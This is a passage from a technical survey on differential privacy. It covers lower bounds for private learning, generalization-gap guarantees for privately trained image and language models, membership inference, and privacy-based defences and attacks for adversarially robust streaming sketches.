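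A month later, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) proved in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* that even some classes of VC dimension 2 need order d·log d records. Several researchers had hoped that classes of small VC dimension would need far fewer. The proof starts from a simpler task with m sets of words, each contained in the next. Each record specifies one of these sets at random, and the learner must name any word in the largest set. Without privacy, it can take a word from the set specified by a single record.

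Under differential privacy, the learner's chance of naming a word that first appears in a particular set is limited by the number of records that name the set, which is roughly n/m. If those records are erased, more than m⁴ candidates could fill the set's place, and each would add different words, so the learner names one of the set's new words with probability below 1/m⁴. At ε = 1, restoring the records multiplies this probability by at most about e^(n/m), apart from the δ term. To succeed, the learner needs the probabilities for all m sets to add up to a constant, so n/m has to be of order log m. Stemmer and Tsfadia then build a class of predicates in which any accurate predictor would solve this task.

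The VC and Littlestone dimensions of a class don't fully determine how many records are needed to learn it privately. In *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning*, Dharangutte and Sanyal (2026) constructed classes that have the same VC and Littlestone dimensions but need different numbers of records.

### What a published ε implies

Published models have an ε far above 0.0038, and often above 0.69, where the additive bound no longer limits the average gap. The multiplicative bound remains useful at larger ε if the training error is low. At ε = 3 and a training error of 1%, it limits the expected test error to about 20%. At ε = 8, the bound is 2,981 times the training error, so it is useful only if the training error is below about 0.03%.

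Most published values of ε refer to adding or removing a record, and converting them to values for replacing a record could double them. The multiplicative bound doesn't need this conversion. If we remove record xᵢ before training, xᵢ is a fresh record for the resulting model. The record-swapping proof then shows that a model trained on n − 1 records has an expected test error of at most e^ε times the training error of a model trained on n records, plus δ. Removing one of 50,000 records should make almost no difference to the test error.

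The published ε also gives a looser bound on the average gap than necessary. A training run satisfies the definition for a curve of pairs (ε, δ), and developers publish a pair with a tiny δ because δ can be the probability of a catastrophic leak. The pair with ε = 0 has a larger δ but gives a better bound on the average gap, which is δ itself. When many steps each reveal very little, the total privacy loss is approximately normal, and one pair determines the rest of the curve. Then a run with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ is also (0, 0.11)-private, so its average gap is at most 11 percentage points. With ε = 8 and the same δ, the limit is 60 points.

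The table applies this to image classifiers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs. The result at ε = 1 is from *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026). The fine-tuned model, first trained on ImageNet without privacy, is from *DP-MicroAdam* (2025). Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) list the other two results in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*.

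| Model | ε | Test accuracy | Largest gap possible at this test accuracy | Limit on the average gap from privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 1 | 56.4% | 43.6 points | 11 points |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 8 | 81.4% | 18.6 points | 60 points |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 8 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 60 points |
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 8 | 39.2% | 60.8 points | 55 points |

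At ε = 1, the limit implies that the average training accuracy is at most about 67%. At ε = 8, it adds no information for CIFAR-10 and almost none for ImageNet. *End-to-End Differential Privacy* also reports 83.0% at ε = 1 for a method that protects the photographs but not their labels. The theorems don't cover this method, because a classifier's error on a record also depends on the label.

The largest private language model trained from scratch at its release had a much better guarantee than its ε suggests. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters, trained with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in sequences of 1,024, or about 12.7 billion sequences. Each of the 100,000 batches had about 518,000 sequences, so a given sequence appeared in about four batches. The average privacy loss over the whole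 run is at most

(number of steps)·q²·(e^(1/σ²) − 1).

With q = 0.00004 and σ = 0.614, this is 0.0022. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability changes by more than the square root of half this number, or 0.033. The average gap in the share of wrongly predicted tokens is therefore at most about 3.3 percentage points, whereas ε = 2 alone would only bound it at 76. The smaller bound relies on nobody knowing which four batches contain a given sequence, because the noise is too small to hide the sequence from someone who does.

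This calculation treats the sequences as independent, but long documents fill several sequences, and some documents appear up to seven times. If seven sequences come from one document, the limit for that document could be seven times as large, or 23 points.

### Measured gaps

Papers on private training often report only test accuracy, but a few also report training accuracy. Abadi and colleagues trained a network with differential privacy to recognize handwritten digits and found little difference between training and test accuracy, whereas the gap without privacy grew as training went on. In *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy*, Khatri (2017) trained a network without privacy that reached 100% accuracy on its training data and about 60% on test data. Private training roughly halved this gap.

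*LLM-CEG* (Mivule, 2026), a small proof of concept, fine-tuned the small language model DistilGPT-2 on synthetic clinical records. Without differential privacy, the loss was 0.30 nats lower on training records than on unseen ones. With it, the gap was about 0.033 nats at ε = 8, 2 and 0.5. For a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formal limit on the average gap falls from 0.60 at ε = 8 to 0.06 at ε = 0.5. The measured gap should have changed too if the formal guarantee were what kept it small.

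*VaultGemma* tests for memorization but doesn't compare training and test loss. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, even when they allowed small differences, while every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy had memorized some passages.

### Other reasons for a small gap

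A simple explanation for these small gaps is that noise and clipping stop the model from fitting its training data, so it can't do much better on those records than on new ones. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that language models fine-tuned at ε = 8 and ε = 16 stay close to the model they started from.

Very little noise can be enough to weaken attacks that try to recognize training records. In *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026), noise with σ = 0.01 lowered the test accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 76% to 72%. It also reduced the share of training records that the best attack found, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, from 15.6% to 4.9%. The formal ε at this noise level is far too large to guarantee anything. The formal guarantee has to hold for an observer who sees every noisy update and for a record whose gradient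 always has the maximum length. Ordinary attackers and records rarely meet these conditions.

The number of passes over the data also matters. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) uses this fact to analyse clipped gradient descent without added noise. If each step uses one random record, the probability that T steps use a particular record is at most T/n. Replacing that record has no effect unless a step uses it, in which case clipping limits how far the parameters can move. This argument works best for less than one pass.

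For convex losses, a stability bound specific to gradient descent covers many passes. Suppose that the loss changes by at most C per unit of distance in parameter space, and run gradient descent on two neighbouring samples with the same noise. For a smooth convex loss and a small enough learning rate γ, a step on the shared records never pushes the two parameter vectors apart. Only the differing record can separate them, by at most 2γC/n per step, and the noise cancels. After T steps, the losses on any record differ by at most

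2γC²T/n.

With 50,000 records, C = 1, γ = 0.1 and 5,000 steps, the bound is 0.02 for any ε. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so this bound doesn't cover them. *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (2025) proves bounds for clipped gradient descent without assuming convexity, including versions with Gaussian noise.

When some participants in distributed training are malicious, the noise no longer cancels, and Boudou and colleagues found that it can make a model more sensitive to a single record. Their stability bound has an extra term that is proportional to the noise and doesn't shrink as honest participants contribute more records. In the attack behind their lower bound, the malicious participants first watch the honest updates to find out whether a certain record is present. They then send a harmful update that depends on what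 they found and hide it among the noisy honest ones.

Once the noise is large enough to hide the record, the sensitivity falls in inverse proportion to the noise. Boudou and colleagues found that the measured generalization gap also rose and then fell as noise increased, in experiments where one of seven participants was malicious and each honest one had 200 records. The pattern was clear for simple classifiers on synthetic data and handwritten digits, and roughly similar for a neural network on CIFAR-10. They note that practical values of ε usually lie in the range where more noise widens the gap.

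### Gap and error

Test error is training error plus the generalization gap, and differential privacy limits only the gap. A classifier that ignores its training data and gives every photograph the same label is perfectly private and has an average gap of zero, but on CIFAR-10 it is wrong 90% of the time. VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy, scores 39% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, compared with 61% for a model of the same size trained without privacy. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the scores are 11% and 40%. VaultGemma's developers compare its overall performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

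*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) bounds the test loss of a small network with separate terms for noise in the data and noise added for privacy. The privacy term grows with the square root of the number of training steps, so longer private training can increase the test loss even when the generalization gap stays small.

Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, study how requiring stability limits an estimator's accuracy in general. They call an estimator β-stable if replacing one record changes its output by at most β, on average over the estimator's random choices. For some problems, the best β-stable estimator is about as accurate as the best estimator of any kind when β is above a sharp threshold, but not much more accurate than a constant estimator when β is below it. For other problems, accuracy declines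 gradually as β decreases.

Estimating the mean of records between 0 and 1 shows how a threshold can arise. The sample average is 1/n-stable. Changing a sample of n zeros to n ones, one record at a time, moves a β-stable estimate by at most nβ, but it moves the correct answer from 0 to 1. The average error is therefore at least (1 − nβ)/2 on at least one of the all-zeros and all-ones samples. At β = 1/(10n), this bound is 0.45, compared with an error of 0.5 for an estimator that always answers 1/2.

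The loss of accuracy also depends on how one measures stability. Chakraborty and colleagues compare the condition above with a weaker one that averages over the choice of record. For bounded records, the two conditions reduce accuracy by about the same amount. If records can take extreme values, the weaker condition reduces accuracy much less, because one extreme record can move the estimate a long way while most records barely affect it.

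Privacy doesn't always increase the test error. In Mivule's experiment, the private models predicted general text better than the non-private model, which had overfitted to the narrow clinical data. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) proves that gradient descent with privacy noise can have higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient descent, using a classification task constructed for this purpose.

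### Why a small gap does not imply privacy

Attackers can often recognize training records by their unusually low loss. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that such attacks succeed more often on models with a larger generalization gap. But a model with a tiny gap can still reveal its training data, because the gap only measures the average loss over all records, whereas privacy has to protect each record against every use of the output.

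Suppose each of 1,000 records is a list of 16,000 coin flips, scaled to a vector of length 1. The model is the average of these vectors, and its loss on a record is minus the inner product of the model and the record. The expected loss is 0 on a fresh record and −0.001 on a training record, because each training record makes up a thousandth of the model. The generalization gap is therefore 0.001, on a loss that can range from −1 to 1. But the loss on a single record has a standard deviation of only about 0.00025, so an attacker who guesses that every record with a loss below −0.0005 was in the sample is right about 98% of the time.

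Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, proves a similar result for every accurate learner in a large class of problems, including logistic regression with many features. An attacker receives n pairs of records, each with one from the sample and one fresh, and sees only the difference between the model's losses on each pair. If the learner reaches the desired accuracy with about as few records as possible, then for some population these differences reveal a number of bits proportional to n about which records were in the sample. The generalization gap is still at most of order 1/√n for every learner on these problems, accurate or not. If a learner that meets the accuracy and sample-size condition is differentially private, its ε can't be much smaller than 1 unless δ is at least of the same order as the permitted excess loss.

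## Data-stream sketches whose hidden randomness plays the part of the sample

A website may not have enough memory to count its different visitors by storing every visitor's identifier. It can instead keep a *sketch*, a small random summary that it updates with each visit. The common bottom-k sketch gives every possible identifier a random priority between 0 and 1 and stores only the s lowest priorities among the visitors so far. (We use s for the size because k stands for the number of answers below.) Repeat visits don't change the sketch, because a visitor's priority stays the same. If the highest stored priority is τ, about s/τ different people have visited. With s = 10,000, the typical error is 1%, however many visitors there are.

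This accuracy requires the visitors to be independent of the priorities, but a sketch's answers can reveal its random choices. *Adaptively Robust Resettable Streaming* (Cohen, Gribelyuk and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simpler sketch, which keeps each item with probability p and estimates the total by dividing the number of kept items by p. An attacker adds items one at a time and deletes each one that raises the estimate. With p = 0.01, about 990,000 items remain after a million additions, but the sketch has kept none of them, so its estimate is 0. The same bias can arise without an attacker, for example when a system moves work away from a server whenever its estimated load rises.

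### Many copies and a private median

*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) uses privacy to hide the algorithm's random choices, not the items in the stream. The algorithm feeds the stream to n copies of an ordinary sketch, each with its own random string. These strings are the sample, and the distribution they come from is the population. The algorithm answers with a private median of the n estimates, so replacing one string barely changes the probability of any answer.

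If an ordinary sketch is accurate with probability at least 0.9 on any stream fixed in advance, then the predicate "a copy with this random string is accurate on the stream so far" has a population mean of at least 0.9. An adaptive user chooses the next item after seeing earlier answers, but those answers are private, so by post-processing the stream and the predicate are also outputs of a private algorithm.

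By the theorem for a single predicate, with ε = 0.01 and the monitor proof's limit of 12ε, at least 78% of the copies are still accurate. (Hassidim and colleagues use a limit of 10ε and get 80%.) The private median only needs to have at least 40% of the estimates on each side. It can't be too high, because the 40% of estimates at or above it would then also be too high, and at most 22% of the copies are inaccurate. It can't be too low for the same reason.

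The algorithm also saves privacy budget with the sparse vector technique, as Thresholdout does. It repeats its last answer until a noisy count shows that about half of the copies disagree with it, and only then computes a new median. The privacy budget it uses therefore depends on the *flip number* λ, the number of times the true value can change by a set factor. λ grows with the logarithm of the stream's length if items only arrive, but it can be as large as the length itself if they can also leave, because the true value can then rise and fall repeatedly. An earlier method, by Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, switched to a new copy at every change and so needed about λ copies, while the private median needs about √λ.

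### How many copies k answers require

In the worst case, each of k answers requires a new median. Replacing one string changes an estimate's rank by at most one, so a median with privacy parameter ε₀ has a rank error of about 1/ε₀, ignoring logarithms. This error must be below n/10. By composition, the total ε stays constant if ε₀ is about 1/√k. The number of copies therefore grows as

n ≈ √k,

and the number of answers grows with the square of the memory. Using new copies for every answer gives only linear growth.

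The constants can, though, make the private algorithm need more copies than one without privacy. Suppose the algorithm has to give a million answers, the estimates range from one to a billion in steps of 1%, and the permitted failure probability is 2%. With a total ε of 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε₀ is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The rank error can then reach 35 million, so the algorithm needs 350 million copies. Without privacy, it could answer each question with the median of 35 new copies, using 35 million in total.

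Much of this overhead comes from the additive bound, which requires a small ε even though only a tenth of the strings in the population give inaccurate estimates. A multiplicative bound allows a much larger ε.

### The theorem for records from different distributions

Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer (2025), in *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier*, prove such a bound. Let the n records be independent, each with its own distribution, and let an (ε, δ)-private algorithm choose a predicate. Write C for the number of records in the sample that satisfy the predicate, and μ for the expected number in a fresh sample. For any T ≥ 1,

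C ≤ e^(2ε)·μ + (4/ε)·ln(T + 1) + 2Tnδ,

except with probability below 1/T. With the same exception probability,

e^(−2ε)·μ ≤ C + (4/ε)·ln(T + 1) + 2Tnδ.

The proof adapts the monitor argument. It swaps each record only with a fresh record from the distribution for that position, so different positions can have different distributions. For the first inequality, the monitor gives each candidate the score C − e^(2ε)·μ. It also adds an always-false predicate to the candidates, which scores zero, so the best score is never negative.

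In the example with a million answers, take ε = 0.5 and T = 10⁸. At most 10% of the population is inaccurate, so at most 27% of the copies are, plus 2% for the δ term and a negligible amount for the logarithmic term. That leaves at least about 71% of the copies accurate, which is enough for the median. Because ε is fifty times larger than before, the private median needs about 7 million copies instead of 350 million, which is fewer than the 35 million needed with new copies.

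Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer developed the theorem for a different purpose. They use a single bottom-k sketch instead of many copies, and treat the priorities as the sample, with one record for every possible item. To estimate the size of a set V, they count the items in V whose priority is below some τ. The predicate being counted depends on the item as well as its priority, so each record has to contain both. The item in each position is fixed, so the records have different distributions even though the priorities are identically distributed.

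They also need the multiplicative form, because the counts are tiny compared with the number of records. Suppose there are a billion possible items, V contains ten million of them, and τ = 0.01, so the expected count is 100,000. At ε = 0.02, the additive limit of 12ε allows an error of 240 million items. With T = 10⁶ and δ = 10⁻¹³, the new theorem limits the error to about 7,000, or 7% of the expected count.

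### Charging each item separately

Their estimator raises τ in small steps until the noisy count of stored priorities below τ passes a threshold slightly below s. It then divides the threshold by τ to estimate the size of V. Steps that don't pass the threshold add almost nothing to the privacy loss. When a step passes, ordinary composition would add to the privacy loss of every item in the sample. Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer use a privacy analysis by Cohen and Lyu to add only to the loss of the items included in the count.

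If no item is included in more than r successful counts, r takes the place of k in the composition rule. Ignoring logarithms, the requirement of √k/α² records for k statistical queries then becomes a sketch size of

s ≈ √r/α².

The sketch can therefore answer exponentially many adaptive questions in s, if each item takes part in at most about α⁴s² of them. This limit is plausible for videos or web pages whose popularity fades, but some items may stay popular. A second version of the estimator keeps a tally for each item and retires the item, ignoring it from then on, once the tally reaches r. An answer remains accurate if at most αs/4 of the stored items have been retired, as long as no question ever involves a sketch with more than half of its items retired.

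In simulations, the researchers drew sets of 5,000 items from a million and counted how many questions each analysis would cover. The analysis that accounts for each item separately covered more than 100 times as many questions when all items were equally popular, and 40 and 12 times as many for two increasingly skewed distributions. The large gain under equal popularity makes sense because each item then appears in only one question in 200.

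The method is specific to the bottom-k sketch. The researchers conjecture that it extends to related ways of counting distinct items. It can't extend to the AMS sketch, a standard way to estimate the Euclidean norm of a vector, because known attacks on that sketch succeed after about s² questions even if no two questions share an item.

### Attacks on fixed sketches

Standard estimators fail after far fewer queries than the quadratic limit. In *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, Ahmadian and Cohen (2024) queried the estimated sizes of random halves of a fixed set of items, then scored each item by the average estimate for the halves containing it. Items with very low priorities raise the estimates, so their scores stand out. Against HyperLogLog, the most widely used sketch for counting distinct items, about 4s queries were enough to build sets whose estimated size was wrong by 40%. No query depends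 on an earlier answer, so an attacker could work from an ordinary query log.

A better estimator can delay failure, but only until about s² questions. Cohen, Nelson and colleagues (2024) proved this in *One Attack to Rule Them All* for a broad class of *composable* sketches, which let a user compute the sketch of a union from the sketches of its parts. In this class, the sketch of a random set almost always depends only on a pool of about s items, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the bottom-k sketch, which belongs to the class, these are the items with the lowest priorities.

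The attacker repeatedly asks whether a random set is large or small, and gives every item in the set a point when the answer is "large". Accurate answers have to depend on the pool, so its items score higher on average and, like the sample in the attack on statistical queries, stand out after well over s² questions. The attacker adds high-scoring items to every later set. Once all these sets contain the pool, large and small sets have sketches that look the same, so no estimator can tell them apart. An estimator can avoid revealing the pool only by giving many wrong answers. For composable sketches outside this class, the pool may contain about s² items, and the attack takes about s⁴ questions.

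For the Euclidean norm, it remained open until October 2026 whether a cleverly designed *linear sketch* could do better. Such a sketch multiplies the input vector by a fixed matrix with s rows. Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, proved that for any matrix with more than 40s columns, an attacker can force a relative error of order α with about

s + α²s²

questions, up to a logarithmic factor. In at least one round of the attack, nearly half the answers are wrong. This holds even if the algorithm that answers has unlimited computing power, knows the matrix and the attack, and changes its method after every question.

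The attacker builds each vector from random noise and a signal whose strength determines the norm. Accurate answers must depend on the signal's strength, but the algorithm computes them from the sketch alone, where some of the noise is indistinguishable from signal. Its answers are therefore correlated with that noise. The attacker measures the correlation and puts more noise in the directions it reveals, until strong and weak signals look alike in the sketch.

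Known defences based on privacy allow about α⁴s² questions, which is 100 times fewer than α²s² at α = 0.1. Cohen and Stemmer close this gap for sketches with s above roughly 1/α⁴. They treat the rows of a random Gaussian matrix as the sample and use an algorithm by Lyu that is accurate only on the population.

### Changing the sketch during the stream

These attacks rely on the sketch using the same random choices throughout. An algorithm that follows a single stream can instead make new random choices as it runs. Cohen, Gribelyuk and colleagues do this for streams in which items arrive and leave. Their algorithm flips a new coin each time an item arrives to decide whether to keep it, and protects the flips by releasing only a noisy running total of the kept items.

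Because successive totals overlap, the algorithm can add noise to sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more updates and build each total from these sums. In a stream of a million updates, each total combines at most about 20 blocks and each update belongs to about 20. The noise and the memory therefore grow only with powers of the logarithm of the stream's length, whereas ordinary composition would require noise that grows with the square root of the number of answers. The error is at most α times the largest count so far, which can be much more than α times the current count. No algorithm with little memory can guarantee an error within α times the current count for such streams, even without an attacker.

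Methods other than privacy can also limit how much the answers reveal. For long streams whose updates can raise or lower any coordinate of a vector, Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, explain that a linear sketch needs memory polynomial in the number of coordinates to withstand adaptive updates. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, give an algorithm for the squared Euclidean norm whose memory grows only with powers of the logarithm of that number. Their result disproved, for this norm, many researchers' expectation that every algorithm would need memory proportional to the number of coordinates.

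The algorithm starts new sketches partway through the stream. The current vector is z + q, where z comes from the updates before a new sketch began and q from those after. If z and q are nearly perpendicular, ‖z + q‖² is close to ‖z‖² + ‖q‖², and the algorithm can estimate the two terms separately. If a check against the old sketch shows that this sum is wrong, q must point partly along z or partly in the opposite direction, and the algorithm uses q to improve its approximation of z. It needs only a few such corrections, so its answers reveal little about the old sketch's randomness.

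Sketches that use new randomness lose composability. A company that counts visitors on many servers and merges the results later needs the same random priorities on every server, so its sketches are still subject to the quadratic limit, either on the total number of questions or on the number involving each visitor.
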